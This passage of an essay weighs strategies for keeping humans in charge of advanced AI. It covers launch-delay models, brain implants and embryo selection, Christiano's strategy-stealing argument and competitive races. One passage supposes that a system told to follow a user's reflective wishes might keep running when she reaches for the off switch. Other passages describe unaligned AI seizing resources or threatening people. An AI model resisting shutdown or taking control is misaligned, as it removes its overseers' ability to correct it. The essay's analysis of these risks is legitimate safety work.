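If a launch has about a 5 per cent risk of killing everyone, a year's delay has to cut that risk by just over 0.7 percentage points to save more lives than are lost during the wait. A cut of less than 0.4 points is enough when the risk is about 50 per cent, because the people who die waiting would have had an even chance of dying in the launch anyway. About 7 per cent of the people now alive would die during a ten-year delay, so a starting risk of 20 per cent would have to fall below about 14 per cent.

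Bostrom's model uses a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, because he gives people an average of 40 more years and an equal chance of dying in each. That rate is too high for a short delay, but the true rate will rise as the people now alive get older. He assumes that success would give everyone the yearly death risk of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Under these assumptions, if the only choice were to launch immediately or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the risk of everyone dying was below 97 per cent.

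That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. If people valued each future year of life 3 per cent less than the one before it, the limit would be about 44 per cent even with the 1,400 years.

When people can choose the date, the best delay in his basic model is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

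where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. It produces these delays:

| Risk at the start | Risk falls by 1% of itself a year | By 10% | By 50% | By 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
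| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are short when safety work is very fast, because the work is soon finished, and usually short when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. They are longest when the risk is high and falls gradually.

Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers can then test the system itself, and to slow down again after they have fixed the easier problems. He advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning they should reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. Aguirre would rather they stop before that point, warning that once a dangerous system exists, its owners will be under great pressure to use it and others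 may steal it. Bostrom's pause would produce more safety progress per month, but only if the developer could keep the system secure and resist the pressure to use it.

The 0.7-point calculation leaves out several things:

- It ignores future generations, who would make a longer delay worthwhile. Bostrom says he set this question aside in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and that an overall verdict would have to include other factors.
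- It has no place for outcomes between success and universal death. If AI took control and kept everyone alive as pets, the calculation would count that as a complete success.
- It counts only deaths. AI could also relieve illness and poverty, which is a reason to hurry.
- It assumes that nothing else changes during the delay. A war or an engineered pandemic could make waiting more dangerous, while AI tools that helped doctors could make it less so. If tools prevented half of all deaths, the cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay would also halve.
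- It assumes that a delay works as intended. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects.

People's interests in a delay also conflict, which averages hide. A healthy 20-year-old has roughly a 0.07 per cent chance of dying in the next year, so a year's delay is worthwhile for her even if it cuts the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. An 80-year-old, with about a 5 per cent chance, would need a cut of several points. Bostrom adds that poor and sick people generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Anyone who asks them to wait for the sake of human control owes them an explanation of what the delay will achieve, and probably a share of whatever medicine the slower path produces.

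The decision-maker may also care more about her own survival than about humanity's future. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who want to survive should accept an even higher risk. Better safety techniques might then persuade such an actor to launch a system she would otherwise have held back, which could raise the risk to everyone else.

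## The case for enhancing human minds to keep pace

Keeping humans in charge would slow technological development less if humans could think faster. Supporters of enhancement want to make that possible, but they disagree about what it would achieve.

Some think enhanced people could keep up with AI as it improves. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that humanity could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out how to merge successfully with machines. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* quotes him and argues that augmenting our brains is probably the only way to keep up with what AI will produce. Vance reports in *The Merge* that Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, also expects humans and machines to merge.

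Buterin wants humans to merge with AI because he doesn't want them to become its pets. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said that superintelligence will run the world because it is so much more powerful than ordinary intelligence. He therefore thinks people who want to keep their agency should try to make that superintelligence human. He admits that he could be wrong about the route and would like people to explore about ten routes at once.

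Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also favour enhancement, but they don't expect enhanced people to win a race. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. They hope that enhanced researchers could use the time to work out how to build it safely.

Enhancement has to achieve much more if AI keeps advancing than if governments halt it. Suppose a single enhancement makes researchers four times as productive, while AI doubles its productivity every year. AI makes up the difference in two years, so the researchers need repeated enhancements to keep pace. If governments have halted AI, the fourfold gain lasts, and the researchers only have to solve a problem that isn't getting harder.

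### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records the activity of neurons and uses software to work out what the person is trying to do. In Neuralink's version, a robot inserts flexible electrodes into the brain, and software turns signals associated with movement into commands for a computer. Buterin expects such interfaces to cut the time people and machines take to communicate from seconds to milliseconds. He also thinks people would need much less mental effort to get facts or suggestions from a computer.

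Engineers measure these devices in bits per second, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. In October 2026 Neuralink claimed a record of 11.32 bits per second for controlling a cursor, up from 10.39, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). An able-bodied person using a mouse averages 8 to 10, according to company figures collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). Chip.pl warns that these figures are hard to compare with anyone else's because laboratories use different tasks and counting methods. Still, an implant can apparently match a healthy hand at choosing things on a screen, a wonderful result for somebody who is paralysed.

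Going far beyond the hand may be much harder. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes a survey by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, which found that people type, move, perceive and remember at about 10 bits per second. The estimate counts only choices that affect the outcome. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes many small finger adjustments, but she decides which face to turn only a few times a second. More electrodes could record her finger movements in finer detail without helping her decide faster.

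The connection itself can be much faster. Paradromics (2026), a competitor of Neuralink, reported average rates of about 202 and 230 bits per second in two sheep. It says its device can exceed 200 bits per second with a total delay of 56 milliseconds, so Buterin is probably right that communication could take milliseconds. But the software was identifying sounds that researchers had played to the sheep, which had no decisions to make. Only experiments can settle whether people form plans in their heads faster than existing estimates suggest. Jiang accepts that they might, since those estimates all come from people using their natural bodies.

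The scientist described earlier spends an hour reviewing work that a machine did in five minutes. If she spends one minute of that hour typing and clicking and the other 59 reading and thinking, a perfect interface saves her one minute. Her final "yes" is a single bit, which takes a tenth of a second to express at 10 bits per second.

The scientist would save much more time if an interface could put knowledge straight into her brain. Jiang argues that this would not work for a skill such as playing the piano, because the skill depends on the hands, muscles and hearing the pianist trained with, and another person's are different. Jiang leaves open whether an interface could write in facts. Even if it could, the scientist would still need time to think about them unless the interface also gave her an understanding of them.

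Implants can already pass instructions to an AI agent. Neuralink has tested a system that lets a person with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys control of the muscles, think "Hey, Neuralink" and then state a task. The AI agent Grok then takes control of the computer and carries out the task, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). The same article gives an early result from one trial participant, who produced 75 words a minute with 5.8 per cent errors. At roughly six characters a word and one bit a character, that is 7.5 bits per second, which is within Zheng and Meister's estimate. Because the person chooses only the task and Grok chooses how to carry it out, the agent's actions still need checking, as with any other autonomous agent.

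Healthy people are still a long way from using such implants. Only about a hundred people worldwide have received one in clinical trials, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US regulator had allowed it to begin a "pivotal" trial in people with ALS (Engadget, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, 2026). Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026) notes that this is not approval of the implant, and that the company has not said how long the trial will last. Even a successful trial would show only that the benefits justify brain surgery for people with severe paralysis, who have much more to gain from it than a healthy scientist does.

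Ultrasound might avoid some of the surgery. Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which is developing ultrasound technology to decode information from the brain. It has raised $252 million from investors including OpenAI but has not disclosed what clinical or commercial uses it plans, according to Infobae. Its competitor Bridge Neurotech wants to make a wearable that uses ultrasound to track blood flow, which changes with neural activity. But blood flow takes a second or so to respond, so such a device would struggle to achieve the millisecond response times Buterin hopes for.

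### Choosing and editing embryos

Genetics could improve a person's thinking, including the 59 minutes that an interface does not affect. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A clinic can test the embryos' DNA and predict, imperfectly, which would have the highest IQ as an adult.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated in 2014 how much this could achieve. IQ has a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, of 15 points. Suppose genes account for half the variance in IQ, and embryos from the same parents have half of that genetic variance between them. The genetic differences among the embryos then have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Choosing the best of *n* embryos raises the expected IQ by

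7.5 × *r* × *E*(*n*),

where *r* is the correlation between the prediction and the embryo's real genetic value, and *E*(*n*) is the expected highest of *n* random draws, in standard deviations above the mean. *E*(10), for example, is about 1.54. Shulman and Bostrom's estimates correspond to perfect prediction, where *r* is 1. If the predictor captures only a tenth of the genetic variance among the embryos, *r* is about 0.32.

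| Number of embryos | Gain with perfect prediction | Gain if the predictor captures a tenth of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 5.9 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points | 7.7 points |

Published predictors are closer to the right-hand column, and they usually work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people studied. Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten would only about double the gain, and few parents have even ten.

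A gain of a few IQ points would barely help someone keep up with a rapidly improving AI, but it could matter for a plan that needs a small number of exceptional researchers. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If average parents each chose the best of ten embryos using the weaker predictor, about one in 370 of their children would. With a perfect predictor, about one in 140 would.

Editing an embryo's DNA could in principle produce larger gains. But IQ depends on thousands of genetic variants, most with tiny effects, so a large improvement would require many edits, any of which might cause unintended damage. Another proposal is to make eggs and sperm from the stem cells of selected embryos, combine them into new embryos and select again. Five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 58 IQ points if prediction were perfect and every round worked as well as the first,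 though the gains would probably shrink. Scientists have bred mice from eggs grown in the laboratory, but making usable human eggs has proved much harder.

None of these methods shortens childhood. A child conceived in 2027 would turn 20 in 2047 and would probably need several more years of training before she could contribute to difficult research. Genetic enhancement can therefore help with alignment only if AI development is very slow or somebody stops it for decades.

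At the current death rate, about 14 per cent of the people now alive would die during a twenty-year halt. If superintelligence would otherwise carry a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, then by Bostrom's simple calculation the halt would have to cut that risk to about 7 per cent to save more of the people alive today than going ahead without it.

### Running a brain on a computer

Brain emulation could let people think faster than biology allows. Scientists would have to scan a brain in enough detail to record its neurons and their connections, work out how each part behaves, and run the result on a computer. If it worked, the emulated person could think faster on faster hardware. She could also copy herself, which could turn one good alignment researcher into a thousand.

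The science is still far from emulating a whole mind. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and that of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, in 2024. Researchers have used the fly's wiring to build a simplified computer model that predicts which neurons respond to certain tastes. In 2025 another team published a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain. None of this work emulates an animal's whole mind.

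A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's. The fly's brain has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm's, and mapping it took 38 years longer. At that rate of growth, mapping a human brain would take about another 80 years. Two maps are a poor basis for a forecast, and AI that traces neurons in microscope images could greatly speed up the work. But a map alone isn't enough. Biologists have had the worm's wiring for forty years and still can't reproduce all of its behaviour, partly because the wiring doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience.

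If emulation requires advanced AI, emulated people will arrive too late to compete with the AI that made them possible. Researchers would also learn a lot about how intelligence works before they could copy a particular person, and another laboratory might use that knowledge to build a new kind of AI instead.

### The bird inside the aeroplane

Even if one of these technologies arrived in time, merged humans might not stay competitive for long. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, compares merging a human brain with a very fast AI to building an aircraft around a bird. The bird would only slow the aircraft down, because the engines do everything useful better. Wiblin expects the brain to hold back the AI in a similar way.

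Amdahl's law still applies when the slow reviewer is part of the machine. Suppose a trader merged with a machine needs half a second to approve each trade, and her machine half needs a thousandth of a second to find one. Nearly all the delay comes from her brain. Her employer could make the system about 500 times faster by letting the machine half trade alone, and would face pressure to do so if competitors did.

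Buterin replies that intelligence is different from flight. Engineers can easily specify what an aeroplane should do, and they can improve it with little knowledge of society. Success in human affairs often depends on politics, including deceiving people and detecting deception, and evolution has prepared humans well for that. He adds that we already build AI around the human mind, in a sense, because we train it on enormous amounts of text and video that people made.

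This is a good reason to think human minds contain something useful, but it doesn't show that an AI system needs a living human attached to it. Engineers could learn about wings from a bird and then no longer need the bird. Similarly, an AI system that has learned politics from human writing might practise it without a human. Buterin's reply is strongest for knowledge that people have never written down. Hyperdimensional suggests that a closer connection to the brain could let AI use this tacit knowledge. The human part would then have some value until the AI learned that knowledge too.

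People might also prefer to deal with merged humans even when pure AI is better. Voters might want a human president, and the law might require a human judge. Such preferences and laws could protect merged people's jobs for a long time, but they would also protect unenhanced people's jobs. They are reasons to expect institutions to preserve a role for humans, but they don't show that merging makes humans competitive.

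Wiblin concludes that the merger plan works only if governments can ban pure AI and insist on hybrids, which he thinks would be very difficult. If he is right, people who hoped to avoid a halt by merging would need one anyway. Their ban might even be harder to enforce than a general halt, because inspectors would have to check whether the human in each merged system was still contributing.

### Wise enough to steer

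Yudkowsky and Soares's plan largely avoids the bottleneck objection. If development has stopped, enhanced people don't need to think as fast as a superintelligence. They only need to be wise enough to solve alignment, or to govern well enough that the world uses AI safely. Once they found a reliable alignment method, everyone could use it, including unenhanced people.

A small group of enhanced people might be enough to solve alignment. If 100,000 average couples each used the weaker predictor in the table to choose the best of ten embryos, about 270 of the children would have an IQ above 145, compared with 135 without selection. But nobody knows whether 135 more such people would be enough. The world already has millions of people at that level, most of whom work on something else, so paying more of them to study alignment would be faster and cheaper. Enhancement is necessary only if none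 of them can solve the problem, and then the gains from today's predictors would probably be too small as well.

Intelligence also differs from wisdom. A brilliant researcher can become attached to a bad idea and use her intelligence to defend it. Brilliant politicians still disagree about whose interests should come first, and greater intelligence could make them better at getting their own way. Parents can't select for wisdom until scientists have a good way to measure it.

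Enhancement also raises a problem of trust. People can often check a solution they could not have found themselves, as when a student follows a proof that took a mathematician years to discover. Ordinary researchers wouldn't need to trust an enhanced researcher if they could check her solution to alignment. Otherwise, they would face some of the same difficulty as a person reviewing a superintelligence's work. They would have more reason to trust her, because she would have human emotions and would have grown up among other people, but Vinge's worry about a sinister elite would still apply.

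Even so, enhancement gives a halt a purpose, because waiting for a generation of better researchers is a more definite plan than hoping someone will find a solution.

### What merging could destroy

Merging could also destroy the human agency it is meant to preserve. Jiang points out that brain activity contains many things a person has not decided to express. She may be considering several words, or her brain may prepare a movement that she then cancels. She has to recognise and confirm such a signal before software treats it as her decision. Confirmation takes time, so a company that wanted a faster product would have a reason to leave it out.

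Hyperdimensional describes an AI system that reads the connections between ideas in a person's brain and writes the essay she has in mind within seconds. If she reads it carefully and changes what she disagrees with, she remains the author but loses much of the speed. If she accepts it unread, she may come to think the AI system's opinions were hers all along, whereas a person who approves a bad plan on a screen can at least remember that somebody else suggested it.

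A person merged with a machine may depend on whoever controls the machine half. A company could alter its software, or a criminal could break into it. Buterin recognises the danger of letting machines read and write to people's minds, and would prefer a security-focused open-source movement to lead this work rather than companies with closed products. Open software would let outsiders look for hidden changes, though most users would still have to rely on experts to find them.

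People might not have a real choice about merging, either, even though the project's purpose was to let them decide their own future. If merged workers were much more productive, employers could refuse to hire anybody else. Hyperdimensional says people should be able to opt out for medical, religious or other personal reasons, but doubts that market forces alone would allow it.

Competition could also change what kind of mind survives. Buterin raises this fear in the 80,000 Hours interview, drawing on *The Age of Em*, in which the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy of emulated people. They can copy themselves so easily that their numbers grow until they have to work almost constantly to pay for the computers they run on. An emulation who removed her love of music and her wish for a holiday might be able to charge less for her work. Buterin worries that this pressure could eventually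 select against consciousness itself, and said that his first instinct in such a world might be to board a spacecraft and leave at 99 per cent of the speed of light.

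## The case for slow human principals with fast machine agents

People may not have to merge with machines or think faster if they can get fast machines to work for them. A retired teacher can't trade shares as quickly as a bank's computers, but she can put her savings into a fund that can, and the profits are still hers. Similarly, the security guard in Carlsmith's talk works on behalf of a sleeping parent. Carlsmith distinguishes the guard's labour, the parent's values and the children whom the parent values. Today the same person usually fills all three roles, because most people work to look after themselves, but machines could take over the labour alone.

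Carlsmith describes a future in which everybody has an AI assistant that earns money, fights off attackers and brings back resources for its owner to spend. The owners could be as slow as they liked. He is much less hopeful that people will keep their jobs because customers prefer human priests and poets, since that hope assumes the customers are people who still have money. The plan therefore depends on people owning the machines, and on those machines competing successfully with machines that don't work for people.

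### Copying the faster party

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives the main reason to think that slow human principals with fast machine agents could compete. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99. Christiano would like people to end up with at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources, and they might if they can copy whatever the AI does. The strategy-stealing assumption says that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that gains about as much "flexible influence". For example, if the unaligned AI gets rich by building factories, an aligned AI can build the same factories and give the profits to people.

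Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later how to use it, which suits slow people well. They could spend a century working out what they want while their machines gather resources. Christiano thinks a delay in settling space would do little harm in itself, because our decisions might change the date by decades, while astronomical events take billions of years.

In the economy with a fast sector, the human-run part fell behind only because it grew more slowly. If the people with 99 per cent of the output had owned equally fast machines, they would have kept that share indefinitely.

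### Ninety-nine groups against one

Christiano's hope rests on an argument that Jessica Taylor made in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. She models the contest as a game in which each player chooses an action and the players divide a fixed total of 1. The game is symmetric, so a player's share depends on what everybody does, and possibly on some fact about the world that nobody knows, but not on who the player is.

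Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k* if it knows how its opponents choose their actions. For example, if *k* is 100, people with 99 per cent of the resources can split into 99 groups, each as large as the AI's side. Each group independently picks its actions with the same probabilities as the AI. The AI and the 99 groups are then interchangeable, so they all have the same expected share. The shares add up to 1, so the AI's expected share is one per cent. This works whatever the unknown fact turns out to be, so people don't need to predict the world better than the AI does.

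The 99 groups don't have to coordinate with one another, but the members of each must work together as well as the AI's side does. The guaranteed share also rises in steps, not in exact proportion to a group's size. Suppose five people each put in a dollar and choose red or blue, and those who pick the less popular colour split the five dollars. Two allies who pick different colours will always get at least $2.50 between them, so the other three can't be sure of more than half the money, even though they are 60 per cent of the players. Two of the three can copy the allies, but the third has nobody to pair with.

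Taylor's theorem does not protect a minority. She describes a game in which everyone picks a number and the players who match the majority's choice take everything. If the majority secretly agrees on a random number between one and a million, outsiders will almost always get nothing. So people who plan to fall behind first and copy the leader afterwards can't rely on the theorem. One commenter on Christiano's post found it hard to see how people would come to hold 99 per cent of the resources in the first place, since developers who released systems they had failed to align would probably lose most of the resources to those systems.

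Taylor also doubts that copying is straightforward, because what an agent should do to gain resources depends on where it is and what it has. If a rival gets rich by damming its river, a country without a river has to work out what the equivalent would be. She leaves open how to find such equivalents in general.

### Where copying fails

Christiano's biggest worry is that people can't align AI at all. If every sufficiently smart AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would greatly help someone who wanted paperclips but would be useless to everyone else.

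If alignment is possible but carries a large alignment tax (the extra cost, delay or lost performance of making a system aligned), people can usually absorb a one-time loss, but a lasting gap in growth is dangerous even when it is small. Suppose people start with 99 per cent of all resources and an unaligned AI holds the rest, which grows by 30 per cent a year. If alignment takes a tenth of people's resources once and the remainder then grows just as fast as the AI's, their share falls to 98.9 per cent and stays there. If alignment instead cuts their growth to 27 per cent a year, the AI catches up after almost 200 years. Had the two sides started level, people would be down to 1 per cent by then.

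Carlsmith points out that good values can put people at a competitive disadvantage even if alignment doesn't. A rival may be willing to lie, steal or exploit its workers, and people with moral constraints won't copy it. Liberal democracies have done well for about a century despite such constraints, but he thinks that is too little evidence to rule out nastier systems that compete better. Still, people don't have to match a rival's methods if they can stop it from using them, as a city uses police to stop thieves. Christiano similarly argues that 99 per cent of people can stop the rest from doing something bad if they agree to.

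People also have bodies to protect. An AI that cared only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, and people couldn't make the same threat back. They might be able to threaten its power stations and chip factories, so it isn't obvious which side is more fragile. Christiano thinks people could go into cold storage and wake up when the danger had passed, though he doubts it will come to that.

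If an AI system does whatever its owner wants, an enemy can also redirect it by changing what she wants. She could protect herself by refusing to speak to anyone, but few people would accept that. Christiano imagines that a simple ideology, such as maximising the complexity of the universe, might be easier to spread than a subtle set of values. People who hold the subtle values can't copy this advantage without giving those values up.

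Careful developers take longer to produce each new generation of AI because they have to check that it shares their values. Suppose each generation takes twelve months to build, doubles what its owner can do and needs another six months of checking. After six years, a developer who skips the checks will have built six generations and a careful one will have built four, so the careless developer will be four times as capable. Her machines may no longer share her values, but that doesn't help the careful developer if those machines now run the world.

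Christiano worries less about values changing between human generations. Our own values come from a long series of such changes, so he is inclined to give our descendants the same freedom. He is warier of unprecedented changes, such as those genetic engineering might cause. This matters to anyone who wants to enhance people so they can keep up with machines.

Agents who don't stop to reflect save time too. Carlsmith imagines one whose strategy causes a lot of suffering, and who would give it up on reflection but never reflects. A commenter on his talk adds that a race to launch space probes would favour such agents. This weakens Christiano's claim that a few decades hardly matter. A civilisation that waits fifty years loses very little if the stars are still unclaimed afterwards, but it could lose nearly all of them if somebody else sets off in the meantime.

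Two further failures arise because people want things besides influence. Christiano supposes that an AI with 1 per cent of the resources spends everything on shaping the future, while people spend a tenth of what they have on it and enjoy the rest. The AI would then end up with about 9 per cent of the influence instead of 1. He regards this as a one-time loss, which the majority could partly recover by taxing savers. He is less sure about threats. An AI with 1 per cent of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and people who want the world to survive can't credibly make the same threat.

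An audience member told Carlsmith that agents with bad values may have constraints and weaknesses of their own. He agreed, and admitted that his task was easy because he could search all possible values for ones that beat good ones. Such a search can show that the strategy-stealing assumption isn't always true, but people are only in danger from values that some real agent comes to hold. Christiano also thinks the assumption is strictly false, but close enough to the truth to plan with. That seems reasonable for people who start with a large majority and keep it, but much too optimistic for people who start out equal to their rivals.

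### Orders from a slow owner

The teacher with the investment fund might tell its manager to sell a good company because she dislikes its advertisements. If he obeys, she will do worse than a client whose manager considers only retirement income. Wei Dai raised this problem in the comments on Christiano's post. An AI system that defers to its user's short-term wishes has to go along with her mistakes, while a rival system that plans for the long term makes fewer mistakes and can exploit hers. If she doesn't understand a rival's subtle strategy, she also can't order her system to copy it. Wei Dai concluded that deferring to people is fundamentally in tension with competing in the long run.

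Christiano replied that the orders he has in mind are broad. The user would tell the system to make her money and keep her in control of the company and its profits, rather than say "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". Wei Dai answered that Christiano's earlier writing described much narrower orders, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that Christiano was using narrow orders to argue that the system would be safe and broad ones to argue that it would be competitive.

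Christiano then explained that he meant what the user would want after careful reflection, because she may be unable to tell whether she is in control. This standard makes the system more competitive, but it also lets the system interpret her wishes. If she reaches for the off switch, it might conclude that on reflection she would want to leave it running. Christiano expects a system that understands people well to be right about this on average, but it could still be wrong in her case.

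Wei Dai's objection seems largely right. Narrow orders force a system to keep consulting a slow person, and broadening them leaves most of the decisions to the system. Someone who tells it only to "get rich and keep me in charge" has chosen the autonomous path and hopes to remain the system's owner. That might still be a good outcome for her, but the system would have to be much better aligned than if she checked its work at a few important points.

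### Rivals who can bargain

Even people with perfectly loyal machines could waste most of what they own in a race. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models civilisations that send out "seeds" to settle "oases" such as stars. Each new colony grows and then launches more seeds. Because the seeds travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, he assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in an empty star system, so whoever lands first keeps it. Slower colonies fall behind, and eventually only those that move as fast as they can sustain are left at the frontier. They put their growth into launching so many seeds that, on average, just one from each colony survives to found another.

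Ordinary rivals would all prefer to avoid this. Suppose two civilisations can reach 100 stars between them, and racing uses up 20 stars' worth of resources. If only one races, it reaches 80 stars. The table shows how many stars each has left to use.

| | Second goes slowly | Second races |
|---|---|---|
| **First goes slowly** | 50 each | First 20, second 60 |
| **First races** | First 60, second 20 | 30 each |

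Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 30 stars. If they can make a binding agreement to go slowly, both get 50. This works even if they share no values, because both would rather have 50 stars than 30, even if one wants paperclips and the other wants happy people. Carlsmith is optimistic about such agreements for this reason, and because better technology may make promises easier to keep.

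But the agreement has to bind ships that nobody can catch, so the parties would probably need to make it before the ships leave. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that the kinds of agents who fill the frontier will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during one crucial era. Some agents might plunder their surroundings as fast as possible, while others would try to disturb them very little.

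### Rivals who like the race

Carlsmith uses "locusts" for agents that want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake. He later regretted the word because it makes them sound like pests, but the problem they pose is serious. In the table, an ordinary racer counts the 20 burnt stars as a loss. A locust enjoys burning them, so an agreement to go slowly takes away what it wants and offers it nothing. Carlsmith compares cooperating with it to cooperating with a leopard. An arms-control treaty would fail for the same reason if its parties loved building weapons.

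Perhaps some locusts could still bargain. Suppose one cared only about how many stars it eventually burned, not how quickly, and that racing would leave it 50 stars to burn and the other civilisation 30. A deal that gave the locust 60 and the other side 40 would be better for both. But once the locust had burned its 60, it would want the remaining 40, so the deal would last only if the other side could defend them. Carlsmith's locusts also value speed, which leaves even less to offer them.

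Carlsmith therefore thinks the best futures would require people to stop anyone from creating such agents, or at least to keep them from growing powerful. He finds the control this would involve frightening. It would also have to start early, because an agent that doesn't begin as a locust can become one. Companies and states already seek money and power in order to do other things, and those that come to want money and power for their own sake may grow a little faster than the rest.

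### Racing first and choosing later

An agent that can plan can expand quickly without valuing expansion for its own sake. People who wanted to fill galaxies with happy lives could first expand as fast as locust-like agents that value only expansion, and create those lives afterwards. Their probes would need extra instructions, but these would add very little to the data that any such probe has to carry. If the instructions slowed a probe travelling near the speed of light by one part in a trillion, it would arrive less than four days late after a journey of 10 billion light years.

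Even that handicap would eventually matter in an infinite universe, but the universe is expanding and most galaxies are moving away too fast for anybody to reach, so the race has an end. The patient civilisation can use its resources to expand early on, when each new colony may found many others, and save the last galaxies for the lives it wanted to create. If this is right, a civilisation's values have little effect on how well it competes once agents can plan far enough ahead.

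How well this works depends on how much speed the locusts can gain by burning galaxies. Carlsmith gives the example of a locust that burns a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. A rival who refused to do this would be about 100 million light years behind after 10 billion light years. Burning galaxies too would let the rival keep up, but might leave few to enjoy.

The plan also requires probes to keep the same values for billions of years. Computers can compare several copies of their instructions and correct errors, so accidental change should be very rare. But copying a machine is much easier than designing a better one with the same values. In Hanson's model technology has stopped improving, so faithful copying might be enough. While technology is still improving quickly, a developer who skips checking the values of successor machines keeps an advantage over those who check.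 Values would therefore be most at risk in the early years of advanced AI, when people would also have the least experience of passing them on to machines.

### What competition might preserve

A more hopeful view is that competition produced human values in the first place. People who cooperated could defeat people who fought alone, and groups that punished cheats held together better. Kindness, loyalty and a sense of fairness may have spread largely for these reasons. AI systems that had to deal with one another for a long time might develop something similar.

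Competition doesn't always make competitors alike. Plankton live in much the same water and compete fiercely for light and nutrients, yet there are thousands of species. When one species becomes very common, its competitors gain more from exploiting its weaknesses, which stops it from taking over. A world of competing AI systems might stay varied in the same way.

But human cooperation developed under conditions that machines may not share. People can't calculate the consequences of every possible betrayal, so they rely on simple rules such as "don't steal". An AI system with enough computing power could work out each time whether stealing would benefit it. AI systems might never need trust if they could read one another's code, or friends if they could merge. If one became stronger than all the others combined, it would have little reason to cooperate.

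Carlsmith thinks a world of locusts might not be empty. The locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be very intelligent, and any mind that can reflect on itself may be conscious. He suggests we might feel about such a world the way we feel about nature, which has good and bad sides. He is more doubtful about love, because cooperation gives the strong a reason to be nice to one another but not much reason to be nice to the weak.

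People who are slower than the machines and no longer do any useful work would be among the weak. Companies maintain reputations, keep agreements and form alliances because doing so is profitable, but they still lay off workers they don't need. Machines could cooperate perfectly with one another and still treat people the way companies treat those workers.

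## How much speed and quality human involvement costs

Whether a company keeps people involved depends partly on how much they slow the work and how much they improve its quality. Amdahl's law, which Gwern used to argue against tool AI, gives the slowdown. The table applies it to a job that used to take ten hours, and shows how many times faster the whole job becomes when machines speed up every part that people don't do themselves.

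| Share kept by people | Their time in the job | Machines 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 hour | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 6 minutes | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1% | 36 seconds | 9.9 | 91 | 500 |

Cutting the human work in a job from an hour to six minutes less than doubles the job's overall speed when machines are ten times faster, but makes it run about nine times as fast when they are a thousand times faster. At that point, even faster machines would barely help a laboratory that still spends the full hour on human work.

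### Where to put the approval

In the table, the machine stops while a person reads, but it often doesn't have to. If a step can be undone, the machine can keep working during the review and discard the later work if the reviewer says no. If she rejects one plan in ten, about a tenth of the work done while she reads is wasted, whereas leaving the machine idle would waste all of that time. The machine only has to wait before steps that nobody can reverse, such as deleting the only copy of some data or giving a drug to a patient.

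Letting the machine carry on doesn't give the reviewer more hours. If every project needs an hour of her attention and she works forty hours a week, she can supervise forty projects a week, however fast the machines are. A laboratory that wants to run more has to hire reviewers, review less of each project or leave some unreviewed.

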